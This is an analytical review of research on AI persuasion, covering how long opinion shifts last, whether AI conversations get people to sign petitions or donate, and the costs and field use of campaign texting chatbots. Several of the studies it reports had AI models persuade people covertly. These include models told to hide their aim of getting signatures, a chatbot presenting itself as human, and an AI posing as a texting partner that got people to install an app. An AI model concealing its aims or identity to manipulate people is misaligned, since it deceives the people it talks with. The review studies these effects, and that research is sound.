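People who never notice that an AI has misled them won't try to correct the belief, but they may drift back to their old opinion anyway. Most persuasion experiments can't detect this, because the researchers ask for opinions within minutes of the conversation. A few teams have asked participants the same questions again weeks or months later. They report retention, the later effect divided by the immediate one. If an AI moves people 10 points further than a control group, and they are still 4 points ahead a month later, retention is 40 percent.

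Lin, Czarnek and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversations about Harris and Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). The table compares their results with those of the other main follow-ups.

| Study | Subject | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Talking people out of a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 16.8 points | No measurable loss | About 100% |
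| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British policy issues | 1 month | About 8.5 points | About 3 to 3.5 points | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), AI chat | Tuition and benefits for undocumented immigrants | 5 weeks | 0.363 on a five-point scale | 0.206 | 57% |
| The same study, video of a teacher | The same | 5 weeks | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | Harris or Trump | Over a month | 2.9 points | 0.8 to 1.0 points | 26–34% |
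| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | Ten British policy proposals | Median 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| The same study, human persuaders | The same | Median 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |
| The same study, AI | Donating part of a £1 bonus | 4.5 months | 21.3 points | Not detectable | – |

For the one-month British follow-up and the American election study, the later effect is the immediate effect multiplied by the retention.

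The election study has two retention figures because Lin and colleagues calculated it in two ways. Comparing the two models' groups at follow-up gave 26 percent, but the remaining gap was under one point and not statistically significant. Their preregistered method instead asked whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from where they had started. It fits the regression

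$$t_2 - t_0 = b_0 + b_1(t_1 - t_0) + b_2 t_0$$

where $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are a person's ratings before the conversation, just after it and at the follow-up. If nobody drifted back, $b_1$ would be 1, and if the later rating had nothing to do with the immediate shift, it would be 0. The estimate was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44).

In the researchers' simulations, the regression detected a lasting effect in 85 percent of scenarios, compared with 41 percent for the group comparison. But the simulations assumed that the AI caused every change in people's ratings during the conversation. If a rating drifts for some other reason and stays there, the regression counts the drift as retained persuasion. The group comparison's 26 percent is less precise but closer to what the other studies measured. The answers about voting show how noisy the group comparison is. At follow-up, the effect on the share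 who would vote for Harris was still 3.0 points, almost unchanged, while the effect on the share who would vote for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to zero.

### Ten months after the contest with experts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone the AI and the expert humans had tried to persuade. Of the people who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated their agreement again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3), which is small but probably real. Its lead over the human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

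The AI retained 14 percent of its effect and the humans 5 percent, but this doesn't show that human persuasion fades faster. If the humans had also retained 14 percent, about 1.0 point would have remained, well inside their interval of −1.1 to 1.9. The researchers also found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though they had some reason to expect it. The AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people change without much thought tend not to last. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chatbot and the video of a teacher also retained almost identical shares of their effects, and it made no detectable difference after five weeks whether the chatbot had called itself a human or an AI.

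Some of the 11 points that didn't last may have come from politeness towards the researchers, and some from arguments that people found convincing only while they were fresh in their minds. Politeness probably can't explain the 1.9 points that lasted for months.

To test whether the effect on donations lasted, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and asked again how much they would give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 points to 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0), and even at the top of that range it had shrunk by about two-thirds. But a second donation is a demanding test, because some people may have felt they had already done their part. The charity also keeps the first donation however people feel later, so when a persuader wants a single act,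 the effect only has to last until the person acts.

### Fast at first, then slow

The simplest model of fading assumes that people lose the same fraction of the effect every month. The share left after $t$ months is then $R(t) = e^{-kt}$. In the 2026 follow-up, that share was $1.9/12.9 \approx 0.147$ after ten months, which gives

$$k = \frac{\ln(1/0.147)}{10} \approx 0.19, \qquad \text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 2}{k} \approx 3.6 \text{ months}$$

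On this curve, 83 percent of the effect should remain after one month. The 2025 British follow-up found about 40 percent.

Chance variation in the ten-month figure can't explain the gap. Curves drawn through the two ends of its interval predict that 71 and 87 percent of the effect would remain after one month, far more than the 40 percent measured. A curve based on the one-month figure doesn't fit the ten-month figure either. If the effect shrank by 60 percent every month, a half-life of about 23 days, only 0.01 percent of it would be left after ten months.

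A curve with two parts fits both figures. Suppose some of the effect disappears within the first month and the rest fades at a steady rate. From one month onwards,

$$R(t) \approx 0.45\,e^{-0.11t}$$

so about 55 percent of the immediate effect disappears within weeks, and what remains halves roughly every six months. If Chen and colleagues' figure of 57 percent at five weeks replaces the British one, about a third disappears early and the rest halves every four and a half months. In both cases the early loss is faster than the later one.

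The six-month half-life is very uncertain, because the interval around the ten-month result is consistent with half-lives from about two and a half to 14 months. Other curves pass through the same two points. If the effect shrank in proportion to a power of time, another common model of forgetting, 11 percent would remain after 20 months, compared with 5 percent on the two-part curve.

A more serious problem is that the two points come from different studies, neither of which measured the same people at both delays. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o arguing about British political issues with one set of Prolific users. The ten-month figure is for newer models arguing about ten proposals that debaters had picked, with another set of users. Some people in the later study came back after only five months, so the pooled figure may overstate what is left after ten. It is also unclear when the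 early loss happens. A campaign that held its conversations in the week before an election would get most of the effect if the loss took three weeks, but much less if it took one night.

### Why a debunked theory might stay debunked

The 2024 conspiracy study is the clear exception. The drop in belief had not shrunk two months later, whereas about 36 percent of it would have remained if it had faded along the curve fitted to policy opinions. Several explanations for the difference are plausible.

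One possible explanation, for which the evidence is weak, is that other people argue back about policy. Someone whom an AI has persuaded to support a tax will soon hear from its opponents, but may hear little more about an old assassination theory. If this explanation were right, changes of mind should fade fastest on the most contested subjects. But shifts in preference between Harris and Trump, measured during a presidential campaign, faded only slightly more than shifts in opinion on British issues that many people rarely discuss. Shifts in American views on immigration lasted better than either. Lin and colleagues also asked people how closely they had followed election news since the conversation, and found no clear link with how much of their shift in candidate preference had lasted.

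Thinking harder might also make a change last. People in the conspiracy study wrote down the evidence that had convinced them, and the model responded to it. But participants in the British experiments also explained their opinions in writing before the conversation, and most of the effect still faded, so writing down one's reasons is evidently not enough.

The most convincing explanation is that conspiracy theories depend on factual claims, such as that a building could not have fallen the way it did. Someone who learns why that claim is wrong loses a reason to believe the theory and gains another explanation to replace it. An opinion about a tax depends partly on values and party loyalty, which the conversation doesn't address, and a new statistic is one more consideration that people can forget. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews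 psychological research that fits this account. People often keep relying on a false claim after someone has corrected it, and corrections work better when they supply an alternative explanation.

If this account is right, people who remember the conversation should hold on to their new opinion better. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking participants what they recalled. Retention was 17 percentage points higher among those who remembered anything, but the interval runs from 5 points lower to 40 points higher, so the result doesn't support the account or count much against it. The warning about election rumours also became less protective within a week, though it was a fixed text that didn't respond to each person's own reasons.

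Debriefing may add to the difference. Researchers who have had an AI argue for one side usually tell participants so afterwards. Lin and colleagues told theirs not to treat the AI's messages as impartial advice. Hearing this before the follow-up gives people a reason to discount what they learned, whereas a researcher who has had an AI correct a false theory has little to retract. A real campaign wouldn't debrief anyone, so the policy experiments may understate how long its effects would last.

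To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have the same model talk to similar people about either a false theory or a policy, vary the debriefing, and follow both groups for the same length of time. None of the studies in the table did this.

### Canvassers and advertisements

Human canvassing has a reputation for lasting effects. In a 2016 field experiment in Miami, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Kalla later worked with Chen and colleagues, who based their chatbot's instructions on training materials from this line of research. The chatbot's effect still fell by 43 percent in five weeks.

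The two results are closer than they look, because Broockman and Kalla first surveyed people three days after the conversation, whereas the AI studies started measuring within minutes. If much of the early loss happens in the first day or two, the canvassing study would have missed it and measured only the slower decline. On the two-part curve, an effect that halves every six months would shrink by less than a third in three months, which a modestly sized experiment could easily miss. Face-to-face contact may also make the effect last longer. The professional canvassers in the 2026 contest had to type, and the combined effect of all the human persuaders was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

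The effects of television advertising fade faster. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where the incumbent's advertisements ran. The advertisements strongly affected voting intentions, but the effects had largely gone within a week or two, whereas an AI conversation can keep a third of its effect for a month. The effect of a longer one-way message can last just as long as that of a conversation. This was true of the three-minute video of the teacher, which Chen and colleagues had picked because it had persuaded people strongly in an earlier study. Conversation may have a larger immediate effect than a message, but there is little sign that its effect lasts longer.

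### The people who come back

Every follow-up loses participants. About 69 percent of the people who had discussed policy in the 2026 contest came back, as did 66 percent in Chen and colleagues' study and 84 percent in the American election study. If the people who didn't return had drifted further back toward their original opinions than those who did, the published retention figures are too high. Lin and colleagues checked this by assuming that everyone who didn't return had fully reverted to their original opinion. Retention by their regression method fell from 34 to 25 percent. The same assumption would reduce Chen and colleagues' 57 percent to roughly 37, and the AI's 14 percent in the 2026 contest to about 10.

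That is deliberately pessimistic, since people miss surveys for many reasons unrelated to their opinions. A bigger danger is that different kinds of people return from the persuaded and control groups. In the 2026 follow-up, return rates didn't differ between the AI and human-persuader groups, and the AI kept its lead when the researchers reweighted the sample or assumed unfavourable patterns of dropout.

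Hackenburg and colleagues didn't preregister this follow-up. They invited all the persuadees and reused the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments, which left them less room to choose a flattering analysis. They were still free to choose when to run the survey and which results to emphasise. Since the interval for the AI's remaining effect comes within half a point of zero, a preregistered repeat would be useful.

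### Studies that found no fading

Two small studies report that the effects of talking to a chatbot didn't fade over two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to change some of these judgements. Participants came to see some acts as worse and others as less bad, and the researchers write that these effects had grown stronger when 47 of the participants returned two weeks later.

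The data don't show that the effect grew, since the ratings just after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly. On the researchers' index of persuasion, the chatbot's advantage over a neutral one was 0.107 immediately and 0.128 at the follow-up. The interval for the second figure runs from about 0.004 to 0.25, so the advantage could have almost disappeared or doubled. After two weeks, the effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offender was no longer detectable in the overall comparison.

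The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below. Extreme first answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which could explain some of the change. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, because the acts they were paired with had first ratings near the middle on average. The researchers say their supplementary analyses rule this explanation out.

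In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) used a larger sample of 400 people. Their chatbot taught people about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong, and asked them to apply it to examples. Scores on a seven-point questionnaire rose by 0.19 more than in a control group, and the advantage was the same 14 days later. The interval for the change between the two measurements is about 0.09 points either way, so up to half the effect could have faded undetected. The questionnaire also relies on people's descriptions of themselves, and a lesson in humility may teach them to describe themselves as humble.

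Neither study contradicts the fast early fading seen with policy opinions. Two weeks is a short delay, the samples are too small to detect moderate fading, and a judgement about nepotism or about one's own open-mindedness may fade differently from an opinion on a tax.

### Talking to the same AI again

An AI assistant could bring up a subject with the same person every week, which would change the importance of fading altogether. If the two-part curve held, and each monthly conversation added a full 12.9 points, the remains of twelve conversations would add up to

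$$\sum_{n=1}^{12} 0.45\,e^{-0.11n} \approx 2.8$$

times the effect of one conversation, or about 36 points, just before the thirteenth. That is almost certainly too high. The later conversations would have to find new arguments, and people who have already moved have less room to move further.

A more cautious assumption is that each conversation only brings people back up to the original 12.9 points. Their opinion would then fall to about 5 points above its starting level by the end of each month, and rise again with the next conversation. Even then, a few minutes' conversation a month, which is very little work for an AI, would maintain a lasting change. But people might tire of the subject or start to distrust a persuader who keeps returning to it, and each conversation would then have less effect.

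None of the follow-ups can distinguish between these possibilities. Many people in the 2026 contest had several conversations, but within a study each one was about a different issue. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future experiments.

The closest evidence is about skill rather than opinion. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-generated. In each session, participants judged four items and discussed them with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them if they were wrong, and then judged new items alone. Their performance improved by 21 percent on average with the AI's help, but by week four their unaided performance on new items was 15.3 percent worse than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

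The decline may be partly due to boredom or harder items, since the study compared the same few people at different times on a handful of pictures. The evidence that they didn't improve is stronger. Four weeks of being corrected by an AI didn't teach them to spot fakes on their own, which suggests they were relying on its verdicts. An AI that people keep consulting wouldn't need its earlier persuasion to last, because it could give its judgement again each time.

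The researchers had good reason to expect this reliance because they had removed the items the system misjudged in testing. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people sometimes caught their AI giving bad advice, and they followed its advice less over time.

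## Do people act on what an AI persuades them of?

A persuader who wants a signature or a payment can ask for it at the end of the conversation, before the effect fades. In two petition experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026 with 14,779 British adults in total, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people go along with such a request. Software assigned each person one of eight real petitions, such as ones to protect trees, oppose facial recognition or let asylum seekers work. An AI model then spent about seven minutes trying to get the person to sign, under instructions not to reveal that aim. A control group instead chatted with a model about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone had the chance to sign.

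The September study measured three other acts. People could give part of their own bonus, between 50p and £4, to the organization behind the petition. They could click the screen up to 100 times to raise 3p a click for it. They could then leave the money they had raised with that organization or send it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In the March study, people chose where to send 25p of charity money.

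| Act | September 2025 (8,000 people) | March 2026 (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Sent charity money to the petition's organization instead of an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

All the figures are differences from the control group. The researchers reviewed other randomized experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that their own effects were often as large or larger. The rise between September and March doesn't show that models improved, because the researchers also changed the instructions and two of the petitions.

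The clicking result is weak. An extra 2.3 clicks raised about 7p, and the effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. Donations were also only about 8p higher per person than in the control group. The researchers had told the models to get signatures, so any money raised was a side effect.

### Changing opinions and getting signatures

In the September study, the conditions that moved opinion most did not also produce the most signatures. Across its 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the March study, it was 0.18. If changing people's minds is what makes them sign, the two effects should have risen together.

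Supplying facts about the issue was the most persuasive strategy in the 2025 British experiments, but it was not the best at getting people to act. In September, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of randomly chosen instructions, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In March, it was again among the best strategies for changing opinions but was the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points.

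The other March strategies came from research on how to get people to act. In one, the model helped people plan exactly when, where and how they would sign, which psychologists call implementation intentions. In another, commitment escalation, it led people step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge. Others appealed to emotion, to the person's image of themselves as someone who acts, to the regret they might feel if they did nothing, or to evidence that individual actions make a difference. In a combined strategy, the model could choose among all of these and the facts about the issue. The combined strategy did best, at 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6.

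With about 1,000 people per strategy, the combined strategy's 2.5-point lead over implementation intentions could easily be chance. The information strategy trailed the average of the other seven by about 4 points, with a rough interval of just under 1 point to about 7. So it was probably worse at getting signatures, though perhaps not by much.

Even the weakest strategy had four-fifths of the average effect. Much of the rise in signing may therefore have come from what all the conversations shared, such as several minutes' attention to the petition and a request to sign it. To separate these effects from persuasion, the researchers would have needed a group that discussed the petition with a neutral model.

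### What a correlation near zero can show

Fifteen conditions and eight conditions are few for estimating a correlation. The usual approximate interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ conditions is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

This gives a range of −0.47 to 0.55 for the September study and −0.60 to 0.79 for the March study. If the true correlation was the same in both, combining them narrows the range to about −0.37 to 0.51. The data are evidence against a strong link between changing opinions and getting signatures, but a moderate one remains possible.

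Chance errors in each condition's measured effect also pull a correlation towards zero. In the March study, they would shrink a true correlation by only about a sixth, because roughly two-thirds of the variation in signing between strategies was real (the chi-squared value was 22.4, and chance alone would give about 7). In the September study, the conditions may hardly have differed in how many signatures they produced. If so, the correlation would be near zero however closely opinions and actions were linked.

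People's ratings of how much they had learned provide stronger evidence of a difference. Across the September conditions, the average rating had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on opinions and −0.15 with the effect on signing. The researchers had preregistered this comparison for the March study, and found almost the same correlations there. Fifteen conditions were evidently enough to detect a strong relationship.

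The correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. But the correlations do show that ranking models or instructions by how much they move opinion, as most experiments on AI persuasion do, is a poor guide to which would get the most people to act.

### Persuasion and mobilization

In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing and other actions mostly among people who already supported it.

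A conversation can change opinions most in one group and actions most in another, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 supporters of a petition rate it 6.5 out of 7 on average, and 30 of them would sign it. After a conversation, their average rating is 6.6 and 55 would sign. Among 100 non-supporters, the average rating rises from 3.5 to 4.1 and the number who would sign rises from 5 to 8. An experiment that measured only opinions would find most of the effect among the non-supporters, but 25 of the 28 extra signatures would come from supporters.

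Supporters have little room to move up the rating scale, but the researchers checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain the pattern. It also couldn't explain why the extra signatures came mainly from supporters.

The distinction also suggests why facts were less useful for getting signatures. Someone who already wants Parliament's seats to match how people vote doesn't need another statistic about unfair results, but may need a reason to sign today. The election experiments by Lin and colleagues found only inconsistent gains in how likely supporters said they were to vote, but voting happens weeks later and takes more effort than filling in a form on the next page.

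### Raising money for Save the Children

The last experiment in the 2026 contest with experts tested an AI against professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed most consistently in the earlier studies. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

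People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than a control group (interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p more each. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's lead of 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1) is well established, and is more than twice its 5.9-point lead over canvassers in changing opinions. It is less certain that the AI was more than three times as effective, because the estimate of the canvassers' effect is imprecise. If the lead is held at 14.7 points, the AI would be about 2 times as effective as canvassers at the top of the canvassers' interval and about 11 times as effective at the bottom.

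The AI got more people to give, and it got larger gifts. The share who gave anything was 6.0 points higher than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p higher. To see how these combine, suppose that 80 of every 100 people who talked to a canvasser gave, and that they gave 60p on average. (These two starting figures are invented, but they fit the published differences.) Then

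$$0.86 \times 72.9 - 0.80 \times 60 \approx 14.7$$

On these figures, about 10p of the 14.7p comes from larger gifts by people who would have given anyway. This resembles the petition result, in which the AI mostly prompted more action from people who were already sympathetic.

It is less clear how the AI did it. People rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about. The largest differences were in making a concrete plan to give and building up commitments, neither of which the researchers had told it to use. People who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation highly, so these ratings are weak evidence about technique. The petition experiments suggest that an AI free to combine techniques might have raised even more, but nobody has tested this for donations.

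### Costlier acts

All these acts required little of people. Signing meant giving a name and an email address and getting some unwanted emails, and the researchers didn't store the names or addresses, so they couldn't check whether the addresses were real. The donations came from a £1 bonus that people had received for taking part, while the average donor in AppcoUK's real campaign gave about £36. The effect on giving had also disappeared when people got a second bonus months later.

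Results are less consistent in other small-stakes experiments. Akbulut and colleagues compared their chatbot with one-sided cards, a harder test than a neutral chat. Conversations about public policy made more people willing to sign a petition, but didn't significantly increase the number who gave up part of a £3 bonus for a civic group. Conversations about investments led more people to stake a £1 bonus. Conversations about supplements made no detectable difference to whether people gave up bonus money for a trial or asked to consult an adviser.

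Evidence on voting comes mainly from chatbots designed to inform people. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which people who used an AI voter guide reported a stronger intention to vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested another voter-information chatbot and found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or which way they said they had voted. The two tools differ, and people often say they will vote and then don't.

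The best evidence on whether AI can persuade people to do something that costs them real money comes from debt collection, where the AI did worse than humans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both automated and human callers to chase late payments. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the automated callers and passed larger ones to humans within six days. The study compared debts just above and just below that limit. A month after the due date, the automated callers had recovered less than the humans, by 9 percent of the overdue amount. A year later, the gap was still 5 percentage points.

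The lender also randomly assigned some larger debts to automated or human callers for the first few days. On the first call they answered, borrowers called by the machine were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to repay than those called by a person, and those who did promise the machine were less likely to keep their word. Humans took over all the debts on the sixth day and closed most of the gap, but borrowers first called by the machine had still repaid slightly less a year later.

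These callers were scripted programs, not language models. They sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. A current model would argue far better, so we can learn little about today's AI from the size of the gap. The finding about promises may be more lasting, because it concerns how people feel about breaking their word to a machine. It is in tension with the petition experiments, where asking for pledges was one of the more effective strategies, but people could keep those pledges within a minute and with almost no sacrifice.

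People may also respond differently if they don't know they are dealing with a machine. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which automated callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but their success rate fell by 80 percent when they disclosed at the start of the call that they were machines. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 participants texted for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI. When asked to install a harmless app, 46 percent did so for the AI and 18 percent for the person, or about ten people and four. Labels identifying a persuader as an AI have made little difference to how far it changes political opinions, but it is unclear from these results whether labels would matter more when the AI asks people to give up something of value.

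## Would the effects hold outside a paid survey?

Researchers paid nearly everyone in these experiments to hear a persuader out. The main exception, the covert experiment on r/changemyview, had no fair comparison with humans. Voters aren't paid to answer a campaign's texts, and most ignore them. Outside a survey, an AI has to get people to start a conversation and stay in it before it can change their minds, and the paid experiments don't test whether it can. In the 2026 benchmark of newer models by Chen and colleagues, for example, people had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page with the chatbot before moving on.

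The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues combines two survey experiments with a small test of how much it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot, a step missing from paid surveys.

### Chatbots, a video and campaign advertisements

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 Americans on Prolific to four conditions. A control group watched an unrelated video. A second group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he wanted state colleges to charge undocumented immigrants the lower tuition that residents pay. He had taught excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The other two groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. It introduced itself as an AI to one group and as a human to the other.

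The chatbot raised support by only 0.014 points more than the video on a five-point scale. A rough interval for that gap runs from 0.04 in the video's favour to 0.07 in the chatbot's, so the two had close to equal effects, and still did five weeks later. Claiming to be human gave the chatbot no advantage.

The chatbot faced a recording instead of a live opponent, and it was also weaker than it could have been. Its instructions stressed listening, compassion and rapport, but the later British experiments found that supplying facts worked best. It typically wrote 258 words in a whole conversation, fewer than the AI in the 2026 contest with experts wrote in a single message.

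The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds instead of the teacher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the earlier model. It covered immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms. Conversations with the chatbot won over almost the same share of people as the advertisements did. On the five-point scale, the advertisements had a slightly larger effect, by 0.059 points, and the difference was statistically significant.

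### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues then multiply the chance that a person receives a message by the chance that the message persuades someone who has received it. If a campaign pays for each person it reaches, the cost of persuading one of them is

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost of reaching one person}}{\text{share of those reached who are persuaded}}$$

For the denominator, Chen and colleagues started with the share of people still persuaded about a month after the first experiment, roughly 5 in 100 for both the chatbot and the video. They assumed the chatbot would do equally well outside a survey. For advertisements, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain when people saw the advertisement on YouTube. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. They used the lowest, 1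 percent, which leaves 5 persuaded people in every 10,000 viewers.

For the top half, they used campaign professionals' estimate of $50 per thousand YouTube views. To price the chatbot, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to it and got 55 conversations. In a second round, they offered people $1 to take part.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded voter | Possible scale |
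|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 votes from a month of advertising to 42 million people |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 votes if 130 million adults saw it |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 votes if all 110,000 American users took part |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the assumption that a real advertisement keeps 1 percent of its survey effect. With the experts' median of 14 percent, an advertisement would persuade a voter for about $7, a seventh to a tenth of the chatbot's cost. At Google's own prices for YouTube views, $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand, advertisements would be cheaper still. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view, and the two had about the same effect in the survey. So the chatbot persuades voters more cheaply only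 if a real conversation keeps at least 48 to 74 times as large a share of its survey effect as a real advertisement does. Chen and colleagues assumed a share 100 times as large.

Some gap in the chatbot's favour is reasonable, because a person who types a reply is paying attention, while a YouTube viewer may be looking away. But the transcripts suggest that people on Meta engaged less than people on Prolific. The researchers also counted a single typed message as a conversation. Of the 102 people who typed one for a dollar, only 73 typed a second, and counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73. The term "persuaded voter" is also inaccurate, since the experiment measured agreement with a tuition policy.

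Better models would reduce these costs by persuading more of the people they reach, but they wouldn't by themselves get more people to reply. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots weren't yet a much greater threat to democracy than existing campaign methods, mainly because campaigns couldn't get enough people to talk to them.

### Campaign chatbots in the field

Campaigns have since begun using AI to text voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes several firms that sell AI texting to candidates. One of them, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had about half of the 100 campaigns it wanted for that year. A campaign gives Convos its speeches, press releases and website, and the firm says its chatbot discusses nothing else. A person usually writes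 the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Convos also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). The campaign uses the scores to decide whom to contact again, so these systems are partly tools for finding supporters. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, the listening-first strategy that persuaded less than a plain instruction in the British experiments. But participants were paid to stay, so those experiments couldn't test whether a chatbot that listens well keeps unpaid voters talking for longer.

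The best-documented use so far was in the April 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks.

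| Outreach | Contacted | Response | Share | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied | About 0.9% | Defend Our Courts |
| Ace Parsi, candidate for Congress in West Virginia | 23,000 texts | About 400 conversations | 1.7% | The campaign |
| Vector Political, all its clients in 2026 | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000 conversations | About 1.2% | The firm |
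| Chen and colleagues' paid Meta advertisement | 8,253 people | 73 typed at least two messages | 0.9% | The researchers |

These shares are similar, though the groups counted different things. Vector's Marty Santalucia told Javaid that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, several times what his firm's totals imply. The gap may arise because campaigns text some people more than once, or because some replies are too short to count as conversations. He also says 10 to 20 percent of those who engage exchange ten or more texts. If that held in Wisconsin, between 1,000 and 2,000 people there had a conversation that long.

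Taylor won by 20 points, but nobody has published an estimate of how many votes the chatbot won her. She had an 8-to-1 spending advantage, according to PBS Wisconsin. America Votes, a liberal organization, says its coalition of 18 groups in the state knocked on more than 90,000 doors and made over 220,000 calls, while its partners sent over a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail. If a million people voted (a round figure for illustration), her margin would be 200,000 votes, far more than the chatbot could have supplied even if all 10,000 people who replied had switched sides.

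Randomly leaving half of the 1.1 million people without a text would not have settled the matter either. Suppose the chatbot moved 13 percent of those who replied, as in Chen and colleagues' first experiment. Since about 0.9 percent replied, support in the texted group would rise by only 0.12 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 550,000, with opinion about evenly split, is

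$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{550{,}000} + \frac{0.25}{550{,}000}} \approx 0.00095$$

or 0.095 points, so the 95 percent interval would extend 0.19 points either way, more than the effect itself.

A campaign could learn much more by randomizing only the people who reply. The chatbot would argue with half of them and give the others neutral information, such as where to vote. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error would be about one point, so an effect of 5 points would be easy to detect. The campaign would still need a survey afterwards, because ballots are secret. Vendors told Javaid that their clients don't want publicity, partly to protect their methods, so campaigns may run such tests and never publish them.

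### From one conversation to a whole population

Suppose that 2 percent of a population each have one conversation with a persuasive AI. The AI in the 2026 contest moved people by 12.9 points immediately, and 1.9 points remained after a median of ten months. The average shift across the population would then be

$$0.02 \times 12.9 \approx 0.26 \text{ points}, \qquad 0.02 \times 1.9 \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

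Hackenburg and colleagues measured the 12.9 and the 1.9 only among paid British participants who came back for the follow-up. The 2 percent is an assumption, and probably a high one, because texting an entire population would reach only about 1 percent at the response rates in the table. The calculation also assumes that unpaid people react as paid ones do and stay as long (a median of 14 minutes in the contest). It doesn't count friends who hear the arguments secondhand, and including them would make the effect larger.

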